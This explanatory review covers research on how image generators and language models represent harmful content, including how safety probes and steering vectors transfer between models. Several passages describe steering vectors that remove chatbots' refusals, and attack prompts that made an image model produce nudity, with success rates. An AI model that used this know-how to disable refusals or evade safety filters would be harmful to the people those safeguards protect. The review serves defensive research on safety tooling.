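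Some of the gap may reflect the different harms in the image and text prompts. Comparing image tasks avoids this problem because they share the same intended harms and type of output, yet their rates still differed widely. GPT-5 produced harmful images for 26.4% of ordinary text requests and 34.8% of requests to combine two pictures that were harmless by themselves. OmniGen2's rate fell from 55.8% to 26.1%, possibly because it couldn't carry out the harder task. These rates depend on whether a system recognises a harmful request and whether it can fulfil it, neither of which shows how the network arranges harmful concepts.

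### Diffusion and autoregression in language models

Language models allow a somewhat cleaner test of the training objective than image generators do, because some of them also generate text by diffusion. These models start from a masked passage and fill in the words over several passes, using context on both sides. Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs*, studied three models of similar size:

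- Qwen2.5, an ordinary autoregressive model
- LLaDA, a diffusion model trained from scratch
- Dream-7B, which started with Qwen2.5's weights and then underwent diffusion training

Researchers computed the cosine similarity between each token's hidden states in neighbouring layers of LLaDA and Qwen2.5. A value near 1 means that a layer barely changes the direction of the hidden state. In LLaDA, the similarity stayed above 0.95 through roughly the first 13 of 32 layers and then fell in the later layers. Qwen2.5 had no such plateau. Its hidden states also changed sharply from one token to the next at every depth, while LLaDA's early layers gave neighbouring tokens similar hidden states.

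The researchers then removed layers to check whether the plateau was redundant. LLaDA kept about 92% of its performance on mathematics and coding tests after losing six layers. Qwen2.5 kept 85% after losing two layers and 43% after losing four, and it failed almost completely after losing six.

Dream-7B's similarity profile closely followed Qwen2.5's, despite its diffusion training. At least in its base version, Dream-7B tolerated the loss of four or six layers better than Qwen2.5, so the new objective had some effect, but the starting weights seem to have mattered more. The image generators Liquid and Janus-Pro are also built on pretrained language models. If the pattern holds for them, they may keep much of a language model's internal organisation, and an autoregressive image model's starting weights may predict its geometry better than its method of generation does.

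The early plateau may be specific to LLaDA. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* confirmed the smooth change across LLaDA's layers with linear CKA. But *Fixed-Point Masked Generative Modeling* (2026) found nearly the reverse in another diffusion language model, where the later layers were the redundant ones. CKA was 0.938 between layers 4 and 5, dropped to 0.162 between layers 5 and 6, and then stayed close to 1 between neighbouring layers.

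These studies compare layers within each model, which gives little evidence about whether two models share a geometry. Rotating every layer of LLaDA in the same way would change all its concept directions but leave its similarity profile the same. Qwen2.5 and LLaDA could also have different profiles and still separate harmful from harmless prompts along corresponding directions at some depth. None of the three studies used harmful content to test whether the models share a geometry.

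### Different tools, possibly the same geometry

The need for a different editing method doesn't show that the concept has a different geometry. Suppose a diffusion transformer and an autoregressive model represented nudity along the same direction, apart from a rotation. ESD would still fail on the autoregressive model, because ESD's formula requires predicted noise and the model outputs token scores. The failure is expected whether the geometry is shared or separate, so it isn't evidence for either view.

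The successful repairs support this reply. Obliviate's training target is ESD's formula with token scores in place of noise, and its main correction makes both predictions start from the same partial picture. Shakibania and colleagues themselves describe the method as transferring a principle from diffusion models. Zhong and colleagues stabilised training by changing which tokens the network receives. Neither repair required discovering that autoregressive models represent nudity in some new way.

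Erasure methods also don't always carry over between diffusion models. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Uni-AdaVD* that many methods for older U-Net models can't be applied directly to diffusion transformers such as FLUX, which process text and image tokens together. Among autoregressive models, S-VARE edits the cross-attention in Infinity, but LlamaGen has no cross-attention to edit. Which methods can be used therefore depends on how a network feeds the prompt into image generation, and this doesn't match the division between diffusion and autoregressive models.

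Some methods work on more than one architecture. When Han and colleagues applied VCE to FLUX.1-dev, the number of nude body parts in its images fell from 605 to 190, slightly below the 199 left by EraseAnything, a method designed for diffusion transformers. But only the method transferred, because VCE has to be trained afresh on each model.

Uni-AdaVD comes closer to a shared edit, since Zhou and colleagues developed it for U-Net models, diffusion transformers and autoregressive image models. It computes value vectors for the unwanted concept and removes the matching component from the prompt's value vectors, which carry the content that attention passes from one token to another. When Zhou and colleagues swapped the text value vectors for "cat" and "dog" in FLUX, the animal in the picture changed. Swapping the keys, which help determine where attention goes, had little effect.

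But Uni-AdaVD edits only the text's value vectors, which are computed from the text encoder's output, and it recomputes the concept's vectors for each generator. It therefore relies on the generators connecting text to images in a similar way, and their backbones could still represent nudity quite differently. Even the text encoders differed in where they represented the concept. In an older Stable Diffusion model, which uses CLIP, blanking the tokens at the end of the prompt suppressed nudity. In FLUX, which uses T5, blanking either those tokens or the words themselves did not reliably remove a concept. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the encoders' attention patterns, since CLIP accumulates information towards the end of the prompt while T5 spreads it over all the words.

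Prompts designed to attack diffusion models also work on autoregressive ones. Before any concepts were erased, Ring-A-Bell prompts led Infinity-2B to produce nudity 76% of the time, compared with 53% for Zhong and colleagues' ordinary nudity prompts. This suggests that the two kinds of generator have something in common, but it may only be how they interpret sexual language.

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a direct comparison, using CKA or RSA, of how a diffusion backbone and an autoregressive image backbone represent the same harmful and harmless scenes. The nearest studies each examine only one kind of generator. *REAR* (2025) uses CKA to compare the hidden states of an autoregressive image model with the embeddings of its own tokeniser. *LoopREG* (2026) compares diffusion transformers with the vision network DINO on up to 256 images. Neither analysis focuses on harmful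 content.

Comparing both backbones with the same third network, such as DINO, would help show that they resemble each other only if the scores were very high. CKA is the cosine of an angle, so if each backbone had a CKA of *a* with DINO on the same pictures, their CKA with each other would have to be at least 2*a*² − 1. This guarantees a CKA of at least 0.62 when *a* = 0.9, but guarantees nothing when *a* = 0.7, because the two backbones could then resemble DINO in entirely different respects.

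## Whether language models arrange harmful content alike

Most direct measurements of harmful content come from language models, because researchers can give several of them the same labelled requests and record the hidden states. Three studies from 2026 did this with models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Gemma and Phi families. Harmful requests separated clearly from harmless ones in every family, but it's harder to tell whether the models arrange harmful content alike or just represent prompts alike in general.

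### Four chatbots and a thousand prompts

*SKIN-DEEP* (Lee, Lee et al., 2026) gave four chatbots 500 harmful requests and 500 ordinary instructions. The harmful requests came from the safety benchmarks AdvBench, HarmBench and BeaverTails, and the ordinary ones from the instruction datasets Alpaca and OASST. The two sets matched in length but not in topic. For each chatbot, the researchers took the hidden state at each prompt's final token, at the layer that separated the two sets most. They then computed linear CKA between these hidden states for every pair of chatbots.

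| Pair of chatbots | CKA |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.881 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.803 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B | 0.764 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.738 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Gemma-2-9B | 0.681 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B | 0.676 |

Because even noise can get a high raw CKA, they then shuffled one chatbot's prompts and recomputed the scores. The shuffled scores were far lower, and none reached the real ones (p < 0.001), so the similarity is not due to chance.

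But the shuffle destroys every relation among the prompts, including topic, style, wording and harm, and any of these could have produced the high scores. Untrained networks might also pass the test, since Usama and Chang found high similarity between random networks that process the same text. The researchers who ran the shuffle caution that it doesn't control for how each chatbot splits text into tokens or for the lengths of the hidden states.

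Shuffling prompts only within the harmful set and within the ordinary set would be more informative. If CKA stayed high, most of it would come from the split between the two sets. That split may not be about harm, because the sets come from different benchmarks. *GRAFT*, which compared chatbots before and after training on preferences, gives another reason not to read CKA as a score for one concept. Across seven value concepts, CKA varied by only about 8% of its average, while another measure of the hidden states' geometry varied by 64%.

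Chatbots with high CKA also differed in the depth at which they separated the two sets most strongly. *SKIN-DEEP* measured separation by Cohen's d, the distance between the two sets' averages along a direction, divided by the spread within the sets. On held-out prompts, d was between 2.7 and 3.2 in all four chatbots, which means the sets overlapped little. But d peaked in the middle layers of Qwen and Gemma and in the late layers of Llama. For some pairs of chatbots, the curves of d across the layers were negatively correlated.

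The depth of the peak can differ between models with the same architecture. With the prompts in each model's chat format, three chatbots based on Mistral-7B peaked at layers 13, 19 and 22 of 32. Comparing the same layer in every model could therefore make two models look more different than they are.

Mistral-7B-v0.3 also shows that a high CKA may have little to do with harm. On unformatted prompts, its separation peaked at layer 1, which *SKIN-DEEP* dismisses as a reaction to the prompts' format. The CKA comparison used each chatbot's peak layer. If that was layer 1 for Mistral, then its score of 0.803 with Qwen came from a layer where, according to the paper, the separation has nothing to do with safety.

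### Harm and refusal before and during the answer

*HARC* compares something more specific, the angles among four directions inside each model. Two of them are the harm and refusal directions in the prompt, taken at the same positions as in Zhao and colleagues' study. The researchers computed both from 300 AdvBench requests and 300 harmless prompts from UltraChat, a collection of conversations. The other two come from the model's answer, with hidden states averaged over its first 32 tokens:

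harm in the answer = mean(harmful answers) − mean(harmless answers)

refusal in the answer = mean(refusals) − mean(harmful answers).

Refusals and harmful answers respond to the same requests, so the topic largely cancels out in the refusal direction for answers, but it doesn't in either harm direction.

Rotating a model's space doesn't change the cosines between its directions, so these cosines can be compared across models without fitting a map between their spaces. *HARC* reports that in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral-7B-v0.3, Phi-3-14B and Gemma-2-9B, harm and refusal separate during the answer, and each concept's direction in the prompt partly aligns with its direction in the answer. How well harm and refusal separate in the prompt varies more between models. *HARC* describes them as cleanly separated in Llama and Gemma but entangled in Mistral and Qwen.

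The relations recur partly because of how the researchers chose which layers to report. For each model, they picked the layer with the highest score on a measure that increases with the separation between harm and refusal and with the alignment between prompt and answer. They then reported the same relations at that layer. Finding such a layer in five model families is still informative, but it doesn't show that the relations hold throughout each network.

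The results for Qwen also conflict. In a separate analysis in the same paper, the cosine between harm and refusal in the prompt is only 0.05 to 0.17 across most of the network. During the answer, it reaches 0.69 at layer 27, compared with 0.27 in Llama. By these figures, Qwen separates harm from refusal well in the prompt and poorly in the answer, roughly the reverse of the five-family summary. Layer 27 is almost the last in Qwen but not in Llama, which could explain some of the gap between the two models.

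Harm and refusal can be related during the answer even if their cosine is near zero. The average for harmful answers enters the two formulas with opposite signs, so three unrelated averages at equal distances from one another would give a cosine of −0.5. The positive values in both models suggest that a refusal lies further along roughly the same path from harmless to harmful answers.

Matching angles are necessary for an exact transfer by rotation but not sufficient. If two models had the same six cosines among their four directions, some rotation would map all four directions of one model onto those of the other. But that rotation might differ from the one that aligns dogs, wardrobes and the rest of the two spaces, which is the only one that can be fitted on harmless anchors.

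Mismatched angles may matter less than they seem to. The directions for harm and refusal in the answer are about 74° apart in Llama and 46° apart in Qwen at layer 27, so no rotation can map both exactly from one model to the other. But a rotation that split the 28° difference evenly would leave each direction only 14° from its target, with a cosine of 0.97.

### How far a harm direction survives later training

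Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, tested how well a single direction detects harm in 12 models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. The models were a base model, an instruction-tuned chatbot and a modified chatbot that no longer refuses from each of four families (Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3). Each model's direction came from 100 harmful AdvBench requests and 100 harmless Alpaca instructions.

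AUROC is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. The detection rate is the share of harmful prompts that a probe flags when its threshold is set to flag 1% of harmless ones. With a direction tuned to rank harmful prompts above harmless ones, AUROC averaged 0.982 and was at least 0.970 in every model, while the detection rate averaged 0.797. A plain difference of means had a similar AUROC (0.975) but a lower detection rate (0.706), so directions with similar AUROC can still differ in ways that would matter in a deployed filter.

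In three families, a probe based on projections worked well from the early layers onwards. In Qwen2.5, its AUROC fell below 0.80 somewhere between layers 2 and 20 of 24, then recovered near the end. A probe based on angles stayed above 0.95 in those layers, so the information was present but could not be extracted with a simple projection.

Llorente-Saguer then took the plain direction from each base model and applied it to the chatbot trained from that model.

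| Family | Angle between base and chatbot directions | AUROC, base direction | Detection rate, base direction | Detection rate, chatbot's own direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 18° | 0.973 | 0.597 | 0.643 |
| Qwen3.5 | 17° | 0.988 | 0.815 | 0.821 |
| Llama-3.2 | 39° | 0.978 | 0.754 | 0.827 |
| Gemma-3 | 73° | 0.922 | 0.175 | 0.751 |

Instruction tuning left the base model's direction usable in three model families, but in Gemma-3 it rotated the direction by 73°. On the Gemma-3 chatbot, the base direction had a detection rate of only 0.175, compared with 0.751 for the chatbot's own direction. The chatbot still separated harmful from harmless prompts, but mostly along a different direction. The chatbot's direction did about as poorly on the base model, with a detection rate of 0.179. Some of the original direction remained after tuning, since two random directions in Gemma's space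 would almost always be within a few degrees of a right angle.

Llorente-Saguer does not settle what causes the Gemma exception. Model size could matter, since the study tested Gemma-3 only at 1 billion parameters. But in Qwen3.5, the angle stayed between 16° and 18° across models with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters.

Gemma-3 also stood out in *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026), which computed a direction for self-harm in four models. In Gemma-3-4B, the signal was spread over many directions. On one dataset, directions from the first and last thirds of the network had an average cosine similarity of only 0.135, the lowest of the four models. However, *HARC* lists the older Gemma-2-9B among the models with the cleanest separation of harm and refusal in the prompt, so a model's family is evidently a poor predictor of how it arranges harm.

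The choice of hidden state can change the direction as much as Gemma's training did. Llorente-Saguer mostly took the largest value of each coordinate over all the tokens in a prompt, rather than the hidden state at one token. In the four chatbots, the resulting direction was on average about 73° from the one computed at the last token of the same formatted prompts, in the same layer. (The match with Gemma's 73° is a coincidence.) Each direction still detected harm well in the other kind of hidden state, with an AUROC above 0.9. Two studies of the same model can therefore report very different vectors as its "harm direction".

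None of these angles compares one model family with another. The models' hidden states differ in length, from 896 entries in Qwen2.5 to 2,048 in Llama-3.2, and Llorente-Saguer fitted no maps between them. The study shows that every model tested has a usable harm direction, but the models could still arrange harmful content in unrelated ways.

### What else separates harmful from harmless prompts

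A direction can also separate harmful from harmless prompts by features that have little to do with harm, such as punctuation. Llorente-Saguer found that every AdvBench request ended in a punctuation mark, compared with 0.1% of the Alpaca instructions, and that punctuation alone separated the two sets with an AUROC above 0.99. The study therefore removed final punctuation before measuring anything. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), 84% of the harmful instructions ended in a word, compared with 19% of the harmless ones. The harm direction partly reflected this difference, so the researchers stopped using it as a point of comparison.

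This is a serious concern for *SKIN-DEEP*, which took 200 of its 500 harmful prompts from AdvBench and half of its ordinary prompts from Alpaca. It used the hidden state at the final token, where a full stop would have the most influence. If the full stops were left in, all four chatbots received the same cue, which would raise their CKA whether or not they represent harm alike. The same concern applies to *HARC*'s harm direction, which comes from AdvBench requests at the last token of the instruction.

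Removing punctuation doesn't remove every cue. Llorente-Saguer also tested the probes on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Oddly, the probes separated harmful requests from these prompts slightly better than from the everyday instructions in Alpaca. For HarmBench requests, the average AUROC was 0.97 to 0.98 against XSTest and about 0.96 against Alpaca. The AUROC of ShieldGemma, a dedicated safety classifier, fell as expected, from 0.99 against Alpaca to 0.82 against XSTest.

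This makes it unlikely that the probes react only to alarming words. They may react to the form of the prompts, though, since XSTest consists largely of short questions, while AdvBench and Alpaca consist mostly of instructions. A random direction also separated harmful from harmless prompts in the Gemma-3 chatbot, with an AUROC of 0.741 after Llorente-Saguer chose its sign to fit the data. A random direction is unlikely to match any particular concept, so the two sets of prompts must differ in ways that affect much of the hidden state. Length may be one such difference, because a longer prompt gives each coordinate more chances to reach a high value.

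### A matched contrast

To show that two models share an arrangement of harm, researchers would need to remove such cues and then check whether the models agree about harm as well as they agree about harmless differences of the same size. None of the three studies made this comparison. It could go as follows:

1. Write pairs of requests that share a topic and form but differ in harm. For example, one asks how to get into a stranger's email account, and the other how to get back into one's own.
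2. Write control pairs that make a similar change without harm. Here, the person might ask how to help a grandmother get back into her account at her request, instead of how to get back into their own.
3. Check that the hidden states within a control pair are as far apart, on average, as those within a harmful pair. This has to hold in both models.
4. Fit a rotation between the models on unrelated harmless prompts.
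5. Use it to carry each pair's difference from one model to the other, and compute the cosine with the second model's own difference. Average the cosines separately for the harmful pairs and the controls.

Matching the size matters because large differences tend to agree better. Suppose that each model's difference consists of a shared part of length s and a part of length m that is specific to the model, with all these parts at right angles. After a perfect alignment, the cosine between the two differences is

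s² / (s² + m²).

With m = 1, it is 0.5 for s = 1 and 0.8 for s = 2. A harmful contrast twice as strong as its control could therefore appear much better shared, even if the models represent harm no more similarly than they represent the control concept.

XSTest would be a convenient starting point because it pairs many of its safe prompts with unsafe ones. Researchers would still have to write the controls and check that the safe and unsafe prompts have the same form.

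A lower average for harmful pairs than for controls would suggest that something specific to harm, such as safety training or filtered data, had made the models differ more on harmful content. If the averages were equal, the models' general similarity would be enough to explain why they arrange harmful content alike. That result would still help anyone who wants to reuse a safety tool, because a direction transferred between the models would work as well for harmful concepts as for others.

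## Carrying safety probes and steering vectors between language models

Researchers can test whether two language models share a harm direction by computing it in a source model, mapping it into a target model and comparing it with the target's own direction. Transfer between language models should be easier than transfer to an image generator, because both models process text. So far, probes have transferred more reliably than steering vectors. A transferred probe only has to classify the target's hidden states correctly, while a transferred steering vector has to change what the target writes.

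### Steering vectors and the texts behind the map

In *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) transferred steering vectors for eleven concepts between three chatbots, Llama2-7B, Qwen2-7B and Llama3.1-8B. For each pair, they ran the same texts through both models and used ordinary least squares to fit a linear map T from the source model to the target, without a regularization penalty or a requirement that T be a rotation. A steering vector v from the source becomes vT in the target.

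Harmfulness vectors seem to transfer almost perfectly between the chatbots. Without steering, Llama2 produced harmful output for none of the test requests. It did so for 96% of them when steered with its own vector or with one from either of the other chatbots. Across the six ordered pairs of chatbots, the average rate was 94% with transferred vectors and 95% with the targets' own.

However, Huang and colleagues fitted T on the same texts that defined the concept, and this could produce the result by itself. Let the rows of X and Y be the two models' hidden states for those texts. If there are fewer texts than entries in the source's hidden state, which is common for concept datasets, least squares can generally fit them exactly, so XT = Y. A steering vector is a weighted sum of the rows of X, which we can write as v = cX. Then

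vT = cXT = cY,

which is the same weighted sum of the target's own hidden states. If v is a difference of means, vT is simply the target's own vector, even when the two models represent harm in unrelated ways. For harmfulness, the researchers used the main axis of variation among the differences instead of their mean, but that is also a weighted sum of rows.

Their more informative experiment fitted T on texts about a different concept. Harmful output then averaged 51%, ranging from 32% for Llama3.1's vector in Qwen2 to 94% for Qwen2's vector in Llama2. The unsteered rates were only 0% to 4%, so some of the direction probably carried over. But a sufficiently disruptive vector might also break a chatbot's refusals, and the researchers tried random maps only on their multiple-choice concepts, where the answers moved to about 50%, or chance.

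The same problem affects their finding that a small model can steer a large one. A vector from Qwen2-0.5B made Qwen2-7B produce harmful output 88% of the time, although the small model never exceeded 54% when steered with its own vector. But they again fitted the map on texts about harm, and Qwen2-7B also reached 88% with its own vector.

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, avoided this problem by fitting an affine map (a linear map plus a constant) between Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B on ten million tokens of general text. Their vector pointed from 128 harmful AdvBench requests to 128 harmless Alpaca instructions. Adding it to a chatbot makes the chatbot stop refusing harmful requests. The carried vector had about the same effect as the target model's own vector in either direction between the two models. The effects of carried and native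 vectors were also highly correlated for most tasks that used multiple-choice questions about a model's behaviour.

This is better evidence for a shared direction, though the refusal test used only 15 responses at each steering strength. The two models also come from the same family and share a tokeniser. Bello and colleagues first searched for layers and strengths at which steering worked in both models. Their formula also adds the map's constant to the carried vector. That constant should cancel in a difference of means, so part of what they added had nothing to do with harm.

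Bello and colleagues report that Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025) had mixed or negative results with affine maps in *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* and relied mainly on a nonlinear autoencoder. Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues also trained their map on the data used to make the steering vectors, which raises the same doubt as Huang and colleagues' first experiment. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) instead fitted a linear map on the models' output vectors for words, without using hidden states. Vectors transferred this way steered models within the Llama 3 and GPT-2 families, and in GPT-2 they reduced toxic text.

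### Common and rare languages

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) show in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* how much the result can depend on the concept. In each of the Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma-2 families, they used ordinary web text to fit affine maps between a smaller and a larger model. Probes generally transferred well between the Pythia models. For steering, they computed a vector from English to each of 20 other languages in one Gemma model and used it to change the language in which the other model answered 163 prompts. The table gives the share of answers in the intended language for some of these languages.

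| Language | Gemma-2-2B, carried vector | Gemma-2-2B, own vector | Gemma-2-9B, carried vector | Gemma-2-9B, own vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 79% | 81% | 83% | 85% |
| Spanish | 69% | 74% | 69% | 80% |
| French | 77% | 83% | 69% | 9% |
| Swedish | 48% | 69% | 31% | 79% |
| Greek | 48% | 85% | 4% | 87% |
| Czech | 2% | 42% | 0% | 55% |

The German vector transferred almost perfectly and the Czech vector hardly at all, though each model could be steered towards Czech with its own vector. The French result shows that a model's own vector isn't always the upper limit on steering. Languages that are more common in web text tended to transfer better, which fits Bangachev and colleagues' finding that models represent common words more alike than rare ones. Vectors for graphic violence and sexual content may also transfer poorly if these concepts are rare in the text used to fit the map.

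Chen and colleagues had less success with vectors that make a chatbot follow formatting instructions. They suspect this is because they took those vectors at the last token of the prompt, just after the special tokens that mark turns in a conversation. Those tokens don't occur in ordinary web text, so the map never learned to handle them. Researchers often take refusal directions at the same position.

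### Probes across four model families

Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where*, conducted the broadest test of probes. They had a practical problem in mind, in which a company replaces its language model after deleting the labelled prompts it used to train a safety probe. They used six models from four families: Qwen3-4B, Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-4-E4B, Gemma-4-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. Each model served as a source for the other five, which gives 30 ordered pairs. For each pair, they did the following:

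1. They ran 600 unlabelled sentences from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, through both models and recorded the last token's hidden state about 60% of the way through the layers.
2. They fitted a rotation (a Procrustes map) on these hidden states.
3. They trained a probe on labelled prompts in the source and rotated it into the target's space.
4. They used it to score new prompts in the target and compared its AUROC with that of a probe trained on the target itself.

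An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, so they measured the share of the above-chance AUROC that survived, (carried − 0.5)/(own − 0.5). The table gives their results for the simplest probe, a difference of means. The AUROC figures come from the first 12 pairs, which involve only Qwen and Gemma models. The 18 new pairs each include Llama or OLMo.

| Task | AUROC, carried | AUROC, own | Share kept, first 12 pairs | Share kept, 18 new pairs |
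|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful or harmless prompt (hh-rlhf) | 0.978 | 0.980 | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| Unsafe or safe prompt (XSTest) | 0.970 | 0.976 | 98.8% | 96.5% |
| Hard or easy mathematics problem (MATH-500) | 0.776 | 0.787 | 94.6% | 94.4% |
| True or false answer (TruthfulQA) | 0.824 | 0.873 | 85.6% | 86.6% |

The two harm probes lost almost no performance when transferred, even between model families. The researchers matched the lengths of harmful and harmless prompts in hh-rlhf and trained the XSTest probe on a different set of prompts, so length and dataset quirks are unlikely to explain the whole result. SQuAD isn't about harm either, so the exact-fit problem doesn't arise.

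But harm stands out so strongly in these prompts that a rough direction is enough to detect it. Alpman and Altun found that a probe trained directly on the target model needed only about four labelled XSTest prompts to match the carried probe, compared with around 20 for hh-rlhf and more than 50 for MATH-500. A company with even a few labelled examples would therefore gain little from carrying a harm probe.

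A deployed filter also needs a threshold. With the threshold set to flag 5% of safe XSTest prompts, the carried probe caught 81% of unsafe ones, compared with 86% for the target model's own probe. When the researchers set the threshold using ordinary prompts from another dataset, the carried probe flagged 31% of the safe XSTest prompts and the target model's own probe flagged 27%. Anyone who carries a probe without labels therefore still needs a sample of safe prompts similar to those it will screen.

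### When the label depends on the target's behaviour

Some labels depend only on the prompt, such as whether it asks for a bomb recipe, but others depend on the model reading it. Alpman and Altun tested the second kind with sycophancy, where a probe had to predict whether the target model would change its answer to agree with a user's mistaken opinion. For logistic regression probes, AUROC fell from 0.82 with the target's own probe to 0.62 with a transferred one. For difference-of-means probes, it fell from 0.78 to 0.71.

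To find out why, they scored the source model's hidden states with its own probe, but used the target model's labels. Any loss here occurs because the two models give in on different prompts. They then applied the probe to the target's hidden states, where any further loss comes from the direction. Over all 300 test prompts, different labels caused 31% of the difference-of-means probe's loss and the direction caused 69%. On prompts where the user's opinion contradicted both models' own answers, different labels caused 98%.

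These figures come from four models and 32 claims, so the exact shares may not hold elsewhere. The distinction still matters for safety tools, because a probe for harmful requests can transfer between models when the label stays the same, while a probe that predicts refusals has to work despite differences in how developers trained each chatbot.

### Why maps that fit better carry probes worse

Maps that can stretch a space align two models' representations more closely than rotations do, but probes transfer less well through them. Alpman and Altun compared several maps on all 30 pairs, using up to 20,000 SQuAD sentences as anchors. The table gives their results for 20,000 anchors, averaged over the four tasks.

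| Map | Cosine on new anchors | AUROC of carried probe | Cosine of carried probe with the target's own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.647 | 0.891 | 0.434 |
| Ridge regression | 0.802 | 0.871 | 0.086 |
| Kernel ridge regression | 0.805 | 0.875 | 0.141 |
| Rotation plus neural network | 0.758 | 0.877 | 0.125 |
| Neural network alone | 0.786 | 0.852 | 0.065 |

This is because a map can fit the anchors well without preserving most directions. In these models, a quarter of the directions accounted for 97.3% of the variation among SQuAD sentences, so a map that minimises average error mainly fits that quarter and shrinks the others. But the other three quarters held 20% of the squared length of the target's own TruthfulQA probe and 40% of the squared length of its MATH-500 probe.

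Ridge regression kept about 88% of the length along the top quarter of directions and 12% along the bottom quarter. A probe with components of 0.6 along a top direction and 0.8 along a bottom one would become about (0.53, 0.10), which points 43° away from the original. This would happen even if the two models were otherwise identical, whereas a rotation would keep both components at full length.

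Whitening both spaces before rotating, which stretches the directions with little variation, doesn't help probes transfer either. When Alpman and Altun tried it with 600 anchors, the cosine on new anchors rose from 0.60 to 0.68, but the probes' AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.85. For every model pair and task, the spaces matched less closely along low-variation directions than along high-variation ones, and whitening amplifies the directions that match least. Shang and colleagues also whitened their spaces when they compared differences between concepts, so their scores may understate how well a plain rotation would carry a concept direction.

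For the same reason, the probe that works best in the source model may not transfer best. Logistic regression gives extra weight to weak directions if they help separate the source model's training examples. On XSTest, transferred logistic probes had an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.97 for difference-of-means probes. In a test that moved gradually from one kind of probe towards the other, the last step lowered the AUROC on TruthfulQA from 0.93 to 0.87 within a model, but raised it from 0.81 to 0.82 after transfer.

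The content of the anchors also mattered on one harder task, detecting prompt injections (attempts to override a model's instructions) in a dataset that differed from the probe's training data. AUROC rose from 0.78 to 0.89 with 600 anchors split evenly between prose, code, dialogue and languages other than English, while 5,000 SQuAD sentences gave only 0.85.

### Reading and writing

Alpman and Altun studied only probes because their preliminary attempts to put rotated states or weights back into a model failed criteria they had set in advance. They mention this in one sentence of their introduction, so it is weak evidence by itself. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compares probing and steering more directly. It studied truthfulness and sentiment in three chatbots from different families, and carried directions between them with a linear map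 fitted on neutral text. The carried probes kept 81–91% of the target's above-chance performance. In 11 of 12 comparisons, the carried difference of means kept a smaller share of its steering effect than the probes kept of their performance.

Part of the explanation is that probes can work despite large errors in direction. Suppose harmful and harmless prompts are three standard deviations apart along the target model's own harm direction, with normally distributed scores and equal spread in all directions. *SKIN-DEEP* found a separation of about this size. The target's own probe would then have an AUROC of 0.98. A probe carried over from another model and 60° off would still separate the prompts by 1.5 standard deviations, for an AUROC of 0.86. If the same vector were used for steering, however, only a quarter of its squared length would lie along the target's harm direction, and the rest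 would push the hidden state in a different direction.

On MATH-500, probes carried from one model to another kept about 95% of their above-chance AUROC, although their cosine similarity with the target model's own probes was only about 0.13. At that similarity, less than 2% of a carried probe's squared length lies along the target's direction. The rest can lie in directions along which the prompts hardly vary, so it adds little noise to the probe's score. It could still have a large effect on what the model writes if the probe's direction is used for steering.

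Steering can also fail when the direction classifies inputs perfectly, because a model may not use the information that a probe finds. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma-2-2B questions about real and invented entities, such as what the capital of "Norlandia" is. From layer 5 onwards, a probe separated the real entities from the invented ones perfectly. Yet the model made up answers to most questions about invented entities, and steering along the difference of means made it refuse even less often.

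The researchers compared this detection direction with one that controls refusal, which they built from the output vectors for words that begin refusals and words that begin answers. The cosine between them was −0.06, so the two were nearly perpendicular. A second detection direction, also built from output vectors, had a cosine of 0.12 with the refusal direction. Just before answering, the model was copying the name it had read and gave about 99% probability to "Nor". Removing the detection component barely changed this. The component made "The" more likely and words such as "fictional" less likely, so it favoured an invented answer.

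The Jacobian lens helps explain the gap. A steering vector's effect on the output depends on all the later layers, whereas a probe depends only on how far apart two groups of inputs lie at the current layer. Next-token training doesn't force the difference between those groups to align with the word vectors for a refusal.

The failure was less complete than the paper's title suggests. The second detection direction cut invented answers from about 70% to 40%. The researchers also rotated it by 15° towards the refusal direction. Compared with no steering, the rotated vector raised refusals from 13% to 60% on questions about plausible-sounding inventions, with one false refusal among 55 questions about real things. But in the only direct comparison of the rotated and unrotated vectors, on 20 invented entities, refusals were 90% and 85%, a difference of one answer.

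Sometimes one direction can both detect a behaviour and control it. Gemma-2-2B normally wraps JSON, a data format, in extra formatting marks. A direction built from the output vectors of the two possible opening symbols detected this behaviour and, when added, removed it from every test answer. However, a difference-of-means direction for the same behaviour was nearly at right angles to the first. Galeone and colleagues conclude that the cosine between a detector and a control direction can't predict whether a behaviour is steerable, so one has to steer the model and look at its output.

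### What the steering successes did differently

In the successful transfers, the researchers chose behaviours that the vector already controlled in the source model. Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, which connects the representation of harm to the output. Moving the representation of a harmful request towards those of harmless ones can therefore stop a refusal. Gemma-2-2B had no comparably strong connection between detecting an invented name and declining to answer. An image backbone hasn't learned to refuse, so a successful transfer of refusal between chatbots is weak evidence about whether the same harm direction would change a picture.

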